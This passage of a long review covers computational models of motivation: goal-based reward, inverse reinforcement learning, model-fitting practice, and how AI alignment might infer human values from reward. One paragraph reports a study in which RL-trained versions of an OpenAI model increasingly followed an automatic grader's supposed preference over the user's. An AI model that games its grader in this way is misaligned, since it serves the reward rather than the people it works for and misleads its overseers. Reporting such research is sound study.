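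Cavanagh and Holroyd's paper is a theoretical review with no new experiment. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) reports that the reward positivity began to appear at cues once people had learned what the cues predicted. That supports the prediction-error part of the claim, but it doesn't show whether the errors are about rewards or goals, because both kinds should move to the cue. In most such tasks, a correct answer both meets the goal and earns money or approval. A researcher could separate the goal from the reward by marking correct answers with a bitter drink and mistakes with a sweet one. If Cavanagh and Holroyd are right, the signal should appear after the bitter drink.

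### How a neutral outcome becomes rewarding

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) distinguishes ends, which people value for their own sake, from means. By this standard, the abstract images may not have been goals, because a participant told to collect them may only want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. Rigoli finds evidence for two ways that people or animals acquire new ends.

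In the first, conditioned reinforcement, a neutral event becomes rewarding because it has accompanied something already rewarding. Parkinson and colleagues showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar solution, then made the sugar unappealing by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the cue for itself, since they no longer wanted what it had predicted.

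But an ordinary RL learner would do the same without any change to its reward function. Its stored value for the cue starts high and fades only as the cue keeps appearing without sugar. If the cue had become a reward in its own right, its value would not fade. Rigoli reports that such cues do lose their power when they keep appearing alone, which favours the stored-value explanation, but suggests that the cue may keep its worth and merely stop affecting behaviour in that setting, because other conditioned responses return when the setting changes. Nobody has yet tested this properly for cues that animals work to obtain.

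The second way is imitation. Greer and Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct response, but the discs did not improve their performance. After the children watched other children receive discs, the discs did improve their performance, although the children had never received anything in exchange for one. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning and considers such studies the best evidence for it. But the children may have guessed that the discs were useful for something, or wanted what the others had.

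Other evidence for imitation is weaker. In one experiment, people who read about someone trying to earn money worked harder for money afterwards, but only if they had already cared about it. The story seems to have activated an existing goal. It is also unclear how either process could produce an abstract goal. Rigoli speculates that someone who has earned approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might infer a more general aim, such as respecting tradition.

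### What selects the goals?

If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is progress towards goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this and admit that they don't know how people arrive at their goals, but they suggest three possibilities.

People may adopt goals as means to simpler needs. Hunger and cold create a need for money, money requires a job, and a job may require a law degree. The chain ends in evolved needs, so the explanation isn't circular. But it doesn't explain why people choose one route to an income over another, or why a lawyer who has earned more than enough keeps taking cases. Conditioned reinforcement might explain the lawyer, if the work has become a goal in itself through its long association with money and praise. Mountaineering is harder to explain, because it uses up money, warmth and safety.

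Friends, colleagues and advertisers also suggest goals. Their influence can explain why ambitions run in families and why hobbies become fashionable. It doesn't explain why the first person wanted the goal, or why someone copies one friend's ambitions and ignores another's.

The third possibility is that the choice is partly arbitrary and connected to a person's sense of identity. The experiments with abstract images show that people can at least work towards an arbitrary target. But a modeller who accepts this answer can't predict which goal somebody will adopt. At most, they can predict that people will stick to a goal after adopting it, even when an equally good alternative comes along.

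*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) proposes another answer, that people choose goals on which they are making progress in learning, including progress that doesn't yet show in their results. On this account, the walker would stop going back and forth to the café, because there is soon nothing left to learn on that route. The proposal seems less able to explain why someone would do the same kind of crossword every morning for thirty years.

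All four answers end the regress with something other than progress towards a goal: a bodily need, a tendency to copy, chance or a liking for learning. A model needs a separate rule for choosing goals unless it covers only their pursuit. In that case it can take the goal as given, as a model of drinking can with the setpoint for water.

### Adding a goal term to a model

The simplest way to include a goal is to add a weighted term for it to the external reward, as Molinaro and Collins do. Like any other part of a reward function, the goal has to be fixed before people make the choices that the model has to explain. The modeller should therefore assign people a goal or ask them what theirs is before they choose.

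The modeller also has to decide in advance whether the goal rewards progress or only success. Under Juechems and Summerfield's equation, the person saving $1,000 gets some reward from every deposit, whereas under an all-or-nothing goal like Molinaro and Collins's, only the deposit that completes the $1,000 is rewarded. If the saver learns that $900 is the most they can manage, they should keep saving if progress is rewarded, but may as well stop if only success is. Molinaro and Collins's tasks can't show which assumption is right, because each trial ended in either success or failure.

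The weight ω depends on how large the modeller makes the goal reward, so an ω of one half does not mean that goals provide half of someone's motivation. Molinaro and Collins set the goal reward equal to the largest outside reward. If they had made it twice as large, an ω of one third would have produced the same choices as an ω of one half does now.

Success at some goals also depends on how a person pursues them. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) question turning every goal directly into a reward function. If someone wants to finish a crossword without help, for example, the same completed grid is a success or a failure depending on whether they looked anything up. The state can record whether the person had help, as it can record whether the vole had already foraged, but the modeller has to know that this matters to the person.

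A good check is to fit ω under one goal, then use the same value to predict people's choices under another. Suppose the people who chose among symbols worth 14, 50 and 86 points are now asked to collect payouts as close to 50 as possible. With ω still at 0.46, the 50-point symbol is worth 0.54 × 0.50 + 0.46 = 0.73 and the 86-point symbol is worth 0.54 × 0.86 = 0.46, so people should switch to the 50-point symbol. If they were only ranking payouts by size, they should stay with the 86-point symbol. The researcher could then stop paying them and leave the room, to see whether they have come to value the new goal for itself and carry on.

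## Testing the model against its rivals

A modeller who can add needs, setpoints, bonuses and goals to a reward function can eventually fit anything an animal does, so a close fit is weak evidence for the model. A correct prediction is much stronger evidence if it was made before anyone had seen the data and rival models predicted something else.

### A reward for whatever the animal did

Any behaviour maximises reward if the reward is defined afterwards as 1 for whatever the animal did and 0 for everything else. Such a reward perfectly fits a rat that turned left on Monday and right on Tuesday, but it can't be used to predict what the rat will do on Wednesday.

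This problem arises formally in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), partly to find out what a natural system is optimising. They found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow consider the method promising for studying animals in mazes, so the problem affects biologists too.

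Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's main theorem. A plan π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the plan and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the state values. In words, following the plan must always lead to at least as much value as taking any other action once and then returning to the plan.

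If a rat can move freely between two chambers and always goes to the left one and stays there, the condition reduces to r_L ≥ r_R, where r_L and r_R are the rewards in the left and right chambers. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 5 and 4, 0 and −10, and 0 and 0. Equal rewards are a solution in every experiment, because an animal that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer one behaviour to another.

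Amin and Singh argue that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in their unit and zero point. A researcher can remove the rest of the ambiguity by changing the environment. Suppose a rat always takes food over water. If food is worth 1, water might be worth 0.9 or 0.1. When the researcher offers a choice between certain water and a 50% chance of food, the rat should take the water if it is worth 0.9 and the gamble if it is worth 0.1. Amin and Singh prove that a researcher who can arrange any environment needs only a small number of well-chosen experiments to remove this ambiguity.

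Other work shows which changes help. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that a researcher who can also add rewards of known size can determine the reward function up to a constant added to every state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, when actions have simple linear effects, observing two agents with the same reward function but different discount rates can be enough to determine that function up to a constant. A modeller doesn't always need this much precision because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For example, they may all predict the same choices in the rat's usual cage and differ only in their predictions for a new one.

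These results assume that the modeller knows how the animal turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, and show that any reward function fits any behaviour if the modeller can choose the planner freely. Three explanations are always available:

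- The animal gets 1 for whatever it did and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The animal gets −1 for whatever it did and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The animal gets no reward for anything, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these three are among the simplest. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. These contain little else, so a realistic account of the animal's biases and wants would be longer. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. In the reversed version, the animal wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always fails to get it.

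This result is less discouraging for someone studying animals than it looks, because it assumes that the observer already knows what the animal would do in every situation, leaving nothing to predict. A real researcher has seen the animal in only a few situations, and a reward for whatever it did in those does not predict what it will do in others. But the reversed explanation makes the same predictions as the original in every situation, so testing predictions cannot rule it out. To reject it, the modeller has to assume that animals generally try to get what they want.

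### Motives that only rename behaviour

In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) argue that psychologists often explain behaviour by naming a motive for it. For example, when monkeys solve puzzles or people practise skills without any outside reward, psychologists attribute the behaviour to a "need for competence". Murayama and Jach accept that the idea is useful, because it leads researchers to expect other behaviour of the same kind. But they object that the need is a black box that supposedly produces the behaviour in a way nobody specifies. Equations don't necessarily help, because a modeller can add a bonus to the utility of whatever behaviour needs explaining.

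Murayama's framework would replace the need for competence with a process. A person notices a gap in their knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it, and looks for the information. Finding it is rewarding, which makes similar information more attractive, and the new knowledge exposes further gaps. An agent that works this way keeps learning as if it had a need for competence, although no part of it represents one. The framework also attributes exploration to the reward value of information and years-long interest in a subject to the feedback loop, so researchers can test the two separately.

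In a commentary published with the article, Kennon Sheldon and Richard Ryan object that someone who doesn't already want to know something won't care about the gap, and that the framework doesn't explain why information is rewarding. They also cite experiments in which encouraging teachers to support students' autonomy reliably made the students more engaged. Murayama and Jach concede that their framework is underspecified, but reply that such experiments show that the intervention works, not that it works by satisfying a need for autonomy.

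Other commentators, including Heckhausen and Rheinberg, denied that there was a black-box problem, arguing that existing theories already explain motivation by people's expectations and values. Murayama and Jach reply that "people do more of what they value" describes what motivation does but doesn't explain how people come to value things.

Sheldon and Ryan are right that the framework leaves something unexplained, and Murayama and Jach admit that they can't eliminate motives entirely. But every model leaves something unexplained, so it matters more whether an unexplained term predicts anything beyond the behaviour that suggested it. If a modeller sets the palatability bonus, T, to 6 because an animal ate three units too many, the bonus only redescribes the overeating. It passes a test if the same value also correctly predicts how much the animal will overeat when the food is more concentrated.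 A reward for exploring or for reaching a goal can be tested in the same way.

The philosopher David Spurrett proposes that a theory should also specify how each motive competes with the others, since they all share the use of one body. If a need for competence gets someone off the couch to train, it has to overcome fatigue, because the person can't train and rest at the same time. Need weights meet this requirement because the modeller has to state how much each need counts against the others.

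### Working in the right order

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes how to fit a model without drawing wrong conclusions from it. A model of motivation needs some extra steps, because the modeller also has to account for the animal's or person's internal state.

Before the experiment, the modeller should write down the internal variables of the model and its rivals, and the rules that govern those variables. The rivals should have a real chance of outperforming the model. For a task with two slot machines, Wilson and Collins compare five models: choosing at random, repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss, learning the value of each machine, repeating recent choices regardless of reward, and a combination of the last two.

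The researcher then measures the internal variables or, better, manipulates them. To study thirst, for instance, they could choose at random which animals drink before the test. If they only compared animals that happened to be thirsty with animals that weren't, the groups might differ in other ways too.

Next, the researcher simulates every model on the planned task and looks for a pattern in the raw choices that distinguishes the models. If the models all produce similar choices, the researcher needs a better experiment. Wilson and Collins add that if the pattern doesn't appear in the raw data from the experiment, fitting a model is unlikely to find it.

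Simulated data also show whether the fitting procedure works. In a parameter recovery test, the modeller simulates choices with known parameters, fits the model to those choices and checks whether the estimates match the original values. Wilson and Collins ran this test 1,000 times on a simple value learner that made 1,000 choices per run. They recovered β, which sets how strictly choice follows value, well between 1 and 10 but less well outside that range. Leaving out a minor influence can make the estimates of the important ones less accurate. When the simulated learner also favoured one side, they recovered its learning rate and β much more accurately with a model that included the bias.

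Some parameters of a need-weight model cannot be recovered. The choice between food and water depends on β(m₁V₁ − m₂V₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the need weights. The unit of these weights is as arbitrary as the unit of reward, so the modeller has to fix β or one of the weights, for example by setting the weight for food to 1.

Comparing models raises another problem, because a model with more parameters almost always fits better. In the extreme case, a model with one parameter for each choice, equal to the choice the animal made, fits perfectly and predicts nothing. One remedy is to test the model on data that played no part in fitting it. Another is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which charges for each parameter:

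BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × ln(T)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual choices, k is the number of parameters, and T is the number of choices. The preferred model is the one with the lowest score.

The modeller should also check this comparison by simulating data from each model and counting how often the right one wins. When Wilson and Collins did this with fairly noisy choices, the random model always won on its own data, while the combined model won on its own data only 30 per cent of the time. But if all five models were equally likely beforehand, the combined model was the true source of the data 97 per cent of the times it won. The figure for the random model was only 54 per cent, because it also won on noisy data from other models. These recovery tests are now routine enough that modelling software such as *cpm*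 supports them.

The model that fits best may still be a poor one. Wilson and Collins describe a simulated learner whose best option suddenly became its worst. A model that merely repeats recent choices fitted the learner's behaviour better than one that switches after a loss, because the learner often repeated its choices. But when the repeating model was run on the task, it couldn't respond to the change, since it ignores reward. Modellers should therefore always run the fitted model on its own and check whether it behaves like the animal.

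The last step is to predict what the animal will do in an internal state that it has never been in during the experiment.

### Sixteen choices out of twenty

Suppose an animal that is both hungry and thirsty learns that one cue leads to food and another to water. Each cue reaches a value of 1, and the animal chooses them equally often. The researcher then lets it drink its fill for the first time in the experiment and offers the two cues 20 times without delivering food or water. The animal picks the food cue 16 times.

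A model with one stored value per cue still gives both cues a value of 1, so it predicts food with a probability of 0.5. In the need-weight model, the weight for food is still 1 but the weight for water has fallen to 0.3, a figure that the researcher measured beforehand in other animals. With β at 2, the probability of choosing food is 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × 0.7)), or about 0.8. The log-likelihoods are

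Stored values: 20 × ln(0.5) = −13.9

Need weights: 16 × ln(0.8) + 4 × ln(0.2) = −10.0

The unrounded difference is 3.85, and e^3.85 is about 47, so the choices are 47 times as probable under the need-weight model.

This result depends heavily on setting the weight in advance. If the modeller had instead fitted the weight to these 20 choices, the log-likelihood would still be −10.0, but BIC would add a penalty of ln(20), or 3.0. The scores would then be 27.7 for stored values and 23.0 for need weights, a ratio of only about 11 to 1.

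The calculation also treats the choices as independent. Hungry and thirsty mice tend to choose one reward repeatedly before switching, so 16 food choices could reflect only two or three decisions. The researcher needs to test more animals, and should let some of them eat their fill instead of drinking. If the model is right, those animals should choose the food cue only about 20 per cent of the time, whereas they should keep choosing it if they simply prefer that cue.

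A standard model can make the same prediction if its state includes thirst and the animal has already learned in both states. It then has a stored value of 0.3 for the water cue after drinking. Its log-likelihood is also −10.0, so the 20 choices can't distinguish it from the need-weight model. The table shows the probability of choosing the food cue under three models, assuming a learning rate of 0.1 and a learner that starts in a new state with the values from the old one.

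| Model | First test after drinking | After 20 rewarded trials with each cue in that state | First test when thirsty again |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per cue | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| One value per cue in each state | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Need weights | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

After those 20 rewarded trials, it would take well over a thousand more choices to distinguish 0.77 from 0.80 as clearly as 20 choices distinguish 0.5 from 0.8. Only the first test in the new state clearly separates need weights from a standard model with thirst in its state, and each animal can provide only one such test per new state. The rats that approached the salt lever the first time they were short of salt are valuable evidence for this reason.

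The first test doesn't show that the animal uses need weights, because an animal that remembers which cue leads to water and works out what water is worth now would also choose food 80 per cent of the time. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher needs a task in which the best route changes with the need, such as the corridor where a rat had always turned left for food.

### Parameters that change with the task

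In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested whether modellers can take a parameter from one experiment and use it in another. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the first, participants learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the second, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which button went with each of several pictures, from reliable feedback.

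The average learning rate for positive outcomes was 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task and 0.07 in the picture task. At those rates, a learner needs 10, 2 and 32 trials to close 90 per cent of the gap between its first estimate and a constant reward. Learning rates differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

People's rankings were somewhat more consistent across tasks. Those with noisier choices or higher learning rates for positive outcomes in the butterfly task tended to have them in the other two tasks as well, but people's values in the box task did not predict their values in the picture task. The learning rate for negative outcomes was lowest in the early teens in the box task, but rose with age until early adulthood in the picture task.

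Fitting errors alone can't explain these results. Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who had the same parameters in every task, fitted them in the same way and found that the fitted parameters carried over from task to task. For most parameters and pairs of tasks, real people were significantly less consistent than the simulated ones.

The most likely explanation is that people adapt to the task. When the correct box keeps changing, it makes sense to learn quickly and forget the past. The models also differed. The one for the picture task included a separate working memory, which may have accounted for much of the fast learning and left a low learning rate for the rest. In either case, a fitted learning rate describes how someone learned in one task, so researchers shouldn't treat it as a fixed trait.

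The study did not include need weights or goal weights, but they could have the same problem. If a modeller infers from an animal's choices between cues that water has a weight of 0.3 after a drink, they should check whether the same weight predicts how long the animal will wait for water or how hard it will work for it.

### Small neural networks as a benchmark

Model comparison can only find the best of the models that someone thought to include. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) offers a way to find out what all of those models have missed. Like an RL model, a recurrent neural network carries a few numbers from one trial to the next and changes them after each choice and outcome, but it learns how to change them from the data instead of following a rule specified by the modeller.

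Ji-An and colleagues found that networks with only one to four units often outperformed classical cognitive models. A one-unit network carries a single number, which might represent how much better one lever seems than another. A standard reinforcement learning model always moves its expectation the same fraction of the way toward the outcome, but a network can learn that the fraction depends on what the animal already expects. Ji-An and colleagues see fitting these networks as an alternative to adjusting models by hand, because manual adjustment leaves room for the researcher's own preferences.

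If a small neural network predicts new choices much better than an RL model does, the RL model has missed a regularity in the behaviour. That regularity may have nothing to do with reward. For example, the subject might have a habit of alternating between sides. Adding another term to the reward function could then improve the fit while making the explanation worse.

A network trained only on data from thirsty animals has no information about what they do after drinking, so it may predict their choices then less accurately than a simple need-weight model. The modeller should therefore compare the two models both on new choices in the training state and on the first choices in a new state.

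### Warning signs

Some published models look better tested than they are because the researchers excluded the trials that could have refuted them. In the worked example, each choice after drinking changes the log-likelihood difference by 0.19 on average if the need-weight model is right. Each choice while the animal is both hungry and thirsty changes it by zero, because both models predict 0.5. A researcher who discards every session in which the animal was sated will therefore have no evidence for either model, however many choices they collect. Excluding trials can be justified, for instance if the animal has fallen asleep, but the researcher should set the rule in advance and base it on something other than how well the animal is working.

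In tasks with only one kind of reward, a weaker need can also have the same effect on choices as a lower β. Suppose an animal chooses between one drop of water and two. With β and the need weight both at 1, it picks two drops 73 per cent of the time. This falls to 62 per cent if its thirst halves, or if its thirst stays the same and β halves because it is paying less attention. Adding a choice between two amounts of food would help, because drinking should mainly affect the choices about water while inattention should affect both. Such experiments are scarce in some fields. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published study that had recorded individual dopamine neurons while an animal saw cues for distinct types of reward.

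A third warning sign is a setpoint that the modeller has inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If a rat stops drinking after 14 ml one day and 11 ml the next, setpoints of 14 and 11 ml fit both days perfectly. The modeller should estimate the setpoint from some days and predict the others, or intervene. For example, if the rat reliably stops at 14 ml and the researcher puts 5 ml of water into its stomach through a tube before the next session, the model predicts that it will drink 9 ml. If it drinks 14 ml again, the modeller shouldn't explain the result by raising the setpoint to 19 ml.

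## Inferring what people value from a model of their rewards

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, hope a machine could learn what people value by watching what they do. The machine would infer each person's reward function through inverse reinforcement learning, then use it to decide how to help. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges three assumptions behind such plans: that people approximately maximise expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that their preferences adequately represent their values.

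Someone might not want a machine to maximise a reward function, even if it predicts their choices perfectly. Whether they would want this depends on what, if anything, reward corresponds to in a person.

### Innate signals as basic values

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, considers using a person's innate reward function as the target. This function is an inborn tendency to treat some stimuli as good and others as bad when learning what else to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact are positive, while injury and illness are negative. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends, so these are not part of the function. Butlin argues that the innate function describes a person's most fundamental values, since people learn their other values from it and would have learned different ones in other circumstances.

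Butlin tests a target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. A life high in innate reward would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might also include knowledge and achievement, because people learn, explore and play for their own sake, and some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding.

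The case is weakest on relationships, because Butlin only supposes that high social reward requires real friends. An innate mechanism has to work from faces, voices and touch, so a convincing imitation might produce just as much reward. The values that drive people's learning also may not be the ones that matter most to them. A father may have come to love his daughter partly because holding her as a baby was rewarding, but he would not swap her for a baby who was more rewarding to hold. Evolution may also have made some things rewarding only because they help a limited learner, as opening boxes did in Singh and colleagues' simulation. A machine that took that reward function as the agent's basic values would count opening empty boxes as good for the agent.

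Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. In standard RL, the agent is like a small creature inside the person's head that receives reward from the rest of the brain, so brain stimulation could give it an excellent life. If reward is pleasure, a very pleasant simulated life would also score highly. Finally, people may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or no reward function at all. The last problem is the most serious for value inference, because there may be no single function to infer.

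In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) adds that the innate view reduces science and love to ways of obtaining food, sex and safety. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes a version of the view that partly avoids this reduction. A child who innately enjoys company and displays of athletic skill watches the Detroit Lions with their father and friends, and becomes attached to the team, which then becomes a source of reward signals itself. But a modeller then needs to know the person's history as well as their innate rewards.

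### Satisfied goals as reward

If reward is the satisfaction of goals, as Juechems and Summerfield propose, a machine could learn much of what people value by asking them. These goals could include proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. De Font-Reaulx objects that such goals have a very different function from simple rewards such as calories, apart from the question of where goals come from. A mathematician may work for years on a conjecture without proving it, and a reward for success alone would teach them nothing in the meantime. A reward for progress would help, but the brain would need a way to measure progress towards a proof that nobody has found.

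Goals can also rest on mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to be a lawyer only because they think lawyers are happy, a machine that gets them into law school may serve that goal without helping them. Stated goals are therefore useful but fallible evidence of what people value.

### Reward signals as evidence

In standard RL, reward both trains the learner and defines what it is trying to maximise. In De Font-Reaulx's alternative, evidentialism, innate reward signals train the learner, but the mind tries to maximise a hidden quantity called "basic value". The signals are evidence about basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about an object's distance.

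Formally, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step, u_θ(s, a, s′). After each step the agent receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ, and updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θ) × bₜ(θ)

It then values a state by averaging over the possibilities:

V(s) = Σ_θ b(θ)V*_θ(s)

V*_θ(s) is the value of the state under the best plan if θ is correct. The agent's belief concentrates on the true parameter, θ*, as long as its model is right and the evidence is not systematically misleading. Standard RL is the special case in which the signal is always accurate.

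An animal need not use Bayes' rule. It can put the observation into the ordinary learning rule in place of reward. The learned values still converge on the right ones if the agent stores a separate value for each state, gets enough experience, and receives a signal that is correct on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

(On its own, the learning rule gives only the value of the agent's current behaviour. To reach the values of the best plan, the agent must also improve its choices.)

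Random errors in the signal average out, but a consistent bias does not. In de Font-Reaulx's example of failure, the target is healthy eating but the signal is sugar. Suppose cake has a basic value of 0.5 and lentils 1.5, but their signals average 2 and 0.5. As the person eats both more often, the learned values approach 2 and 0.5, so the person keeps choosing cake. A machine that inferred the person's values from these choices would buy more cake.

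De Font-Reaulx thinks that reflection can correct such errors, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. This is weak evidence for evidentialism, because a standard model-based learner would do the same. Reading the calorie count would change its prediction of the doughnut's consequences but not its reward function. An evidentialist agent that uses only the ordinary rule also runs the same algorithm as a standard agent with a noisy reward, so we cannot tell them apart by how they learn. The theories differ when someone discovers that a signal came from an unreliable source. An evidentialist agent should discount the signal even if it expects no bad consequences.

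It is harder to say what makes one setting of θ the true one. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, and says that this doesn't require objective values. We could explain the behaviour of Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, even if nothing is holy. That is a good reply, but it leaves a problem for a machine meant to help Kurt. The machine can learn what he considers holy, but if nothing is holy, his estimates have no correct answer to converge on. The cake example had a correct answer only because one was stipulated.

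In a related discussion of whether RL agents can be morally responsible, Sripada argues that an agent with bad aims cannot learn better ones in the way that a Bayesian with odd starting beliefs can converge on the truth. The Bayesian's beliefs correspond to the RL agent's learned values. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we score those beliefs, and learning does not change that standard. Evidentialism is compatible with this argument because basic value is also fixed, but something other than learning must then determine which quantity the signals are about.

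### Learning about one's own values

Wentworth and Lorell make a similar proposal in *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*. In their example, a person tries escamoles, enjoys the dish, and then learns that it is ant larvae. Disgust lowers their estimate of how much they value it. Learning that escamoles are healthy raises the estimate again without any reward signal. Finally, the person reflects that people are automatically averse to eating insects, and partly sets the disgust aside.

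That last step is an ordinary inference called explaining away. Suppose the person starts with a 20 per cent probability that eating escamoles conflicts with their values, and an independent 50 per cent probability that they have an automatic aversion to insects. If either one always causes disgust and nothing else does, feeling disgust raises the probability of a conflict to 0.2/0.6, or 33 per cent. Once they are sure they have the aversion, that probability falls back to 20 per cent. If the two causes only sometimes produce disgust, it falls only part of the way.

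One commenter replied that people's values often change, and that a teenager who matures has not discovered values that were there all along. Wentworth and Lorell allow that values can change. They claim only that people reason as though they had real values to discover. They compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television. There is no real apple, but if half the screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the television is faulty, not that the apple has changed.

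Another commenter objected that without a real apple, nobody can say whether the blue half is a fault or part of the picture. Similarly, if someone stops enjoying singing while ill, the illness may be distorting their reward signals, or they may value singing only when healthy. The post's defenders reply that a hidden variable can be useful even when data can never fully determine it, and that people with similar rewards may reach different conclusions because they started with different assumptions. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as psychology, but it means a machine couldn't work out a person's values from their reward signals alone.

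### Reward that shapes a learner

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward trains a learner but is not what the learner pursues. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person comes to care about pizza and friends. On this view, two people with identical reward functions could have very different values because they had different experiences, and a machine should try to learn the values that the training produced.

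Turner later limited the argument to policy gradient methods and similar algorithms, which train tendencies to act. But *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that if the system in training is flexible enough, even these algorithms can produce a learner that itself plans to get reward.

Recent experiments on AI models support this objection. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in RL training, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewarded one coding style, while the user or some other authority preferred a different one. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Later versions tended to follow the grader's supposed preference more.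 The method can't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the results show that RL can make a system's behaviour depend on what it believes earns reward, so the general argument can't rule this out in people.

*Two notions of a goal*, also by de Font-Reaulx, accepts that people don't usually pursue reward as such, but holds that they still use it to measure success. Someone choosing between a favourite restaurant and a new one must weigh a good meal against the chance of discovering a better one, which seems to require a common measure. A defender of Turner could answer that reward had just trained a habit of trying new places. De Font-Reaulx also appeals to the evidence for a common currency, which is disputed.

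### The wireheading test

Wireheading means producing the reward signal directly, for instance by stimulating the brain, instead of through its normal causes. Someone who valued the signal itself should want to wirehead. The table shows what each position predicts for a person who knows what the stimulation does.

| What reward corresponds to | Would the person choose stimulation? |
|---|---|
| An innate signal that people value for itself | Yes, if they believe that it works |
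| An innate response to food, company and other things that people value | No, because it provides none of those things |
| Satisfied goals | No, unless having the signal is one of their goals |
| Evidence about basic value | No, because they know that the evidence is misleading |
| A signal that only trains them | Usually not, unless earlier stimulation has trained them to seek it |

The nearest evidence comes from a study of the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give people a lifetime of pleasant simulated experiences. BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024) reports that about 70 per cent of participants in the study, by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, rejected the machine.

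Their reluctance may have little to do with valuing reality. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that the best explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. De Brigard (2025) supports this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* with a reversed scenario, in which people learn that their present life is a simulation and can choose to leave it. If they cared mainly about reality, they should want to leave.

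Refusal also doesn't show that reward signals are unimportant in learning. Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* that in some RL systems the agent judges its plans by learned values, which can be wrong about unfamiliar situations. A person who has never tried stimulation might give it a low value even if it would produce an enormous reward. Their refusal is evidence against the idea that people knowingly pursue the signal above all else, but it is consistent with every other row of the table. And the machine offers simulated experiences rather than a bare reward signal.

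Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading because it would conflict with their other values, such as caring about dogs. But Turner also expects that most people would rather feel the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat pizza without enjoying it. So people may value some pleasures for their own sake without wanting to give up everything else for them.

It would be more informative to study people who have already experienced an artificial reward and know its source. Evidentialism implies that a rational person would discount such a reward. But people with an addiction can keep wanting a drug even when they know what it does. De Font-Reaulx treats comparable behaviour, such as compulsive phone scrolling, as a pathology that people can resist on reflection. Evidentialism may therefore describe how people reason about their rewards better than it describes how rewards train them.

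### Choosing water after a large meal

Whichever position is right, a machine can go wrong by treating a temporary need as a lasting value. Suppose it observes someone only after large lunches, when food has a need weight of 0.2 and water has a weight of 1. With β at 2, the person chooses water over food about 83 times in 100. A model with one fixed reward function, which sets the value of water at 1 and knows β, infers that food is worth

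1 − ln(0.83/0.17)/2 = 0.2

It concludes that the person values food a fifth as much as water. More observations after lunch will only make the model more confident.

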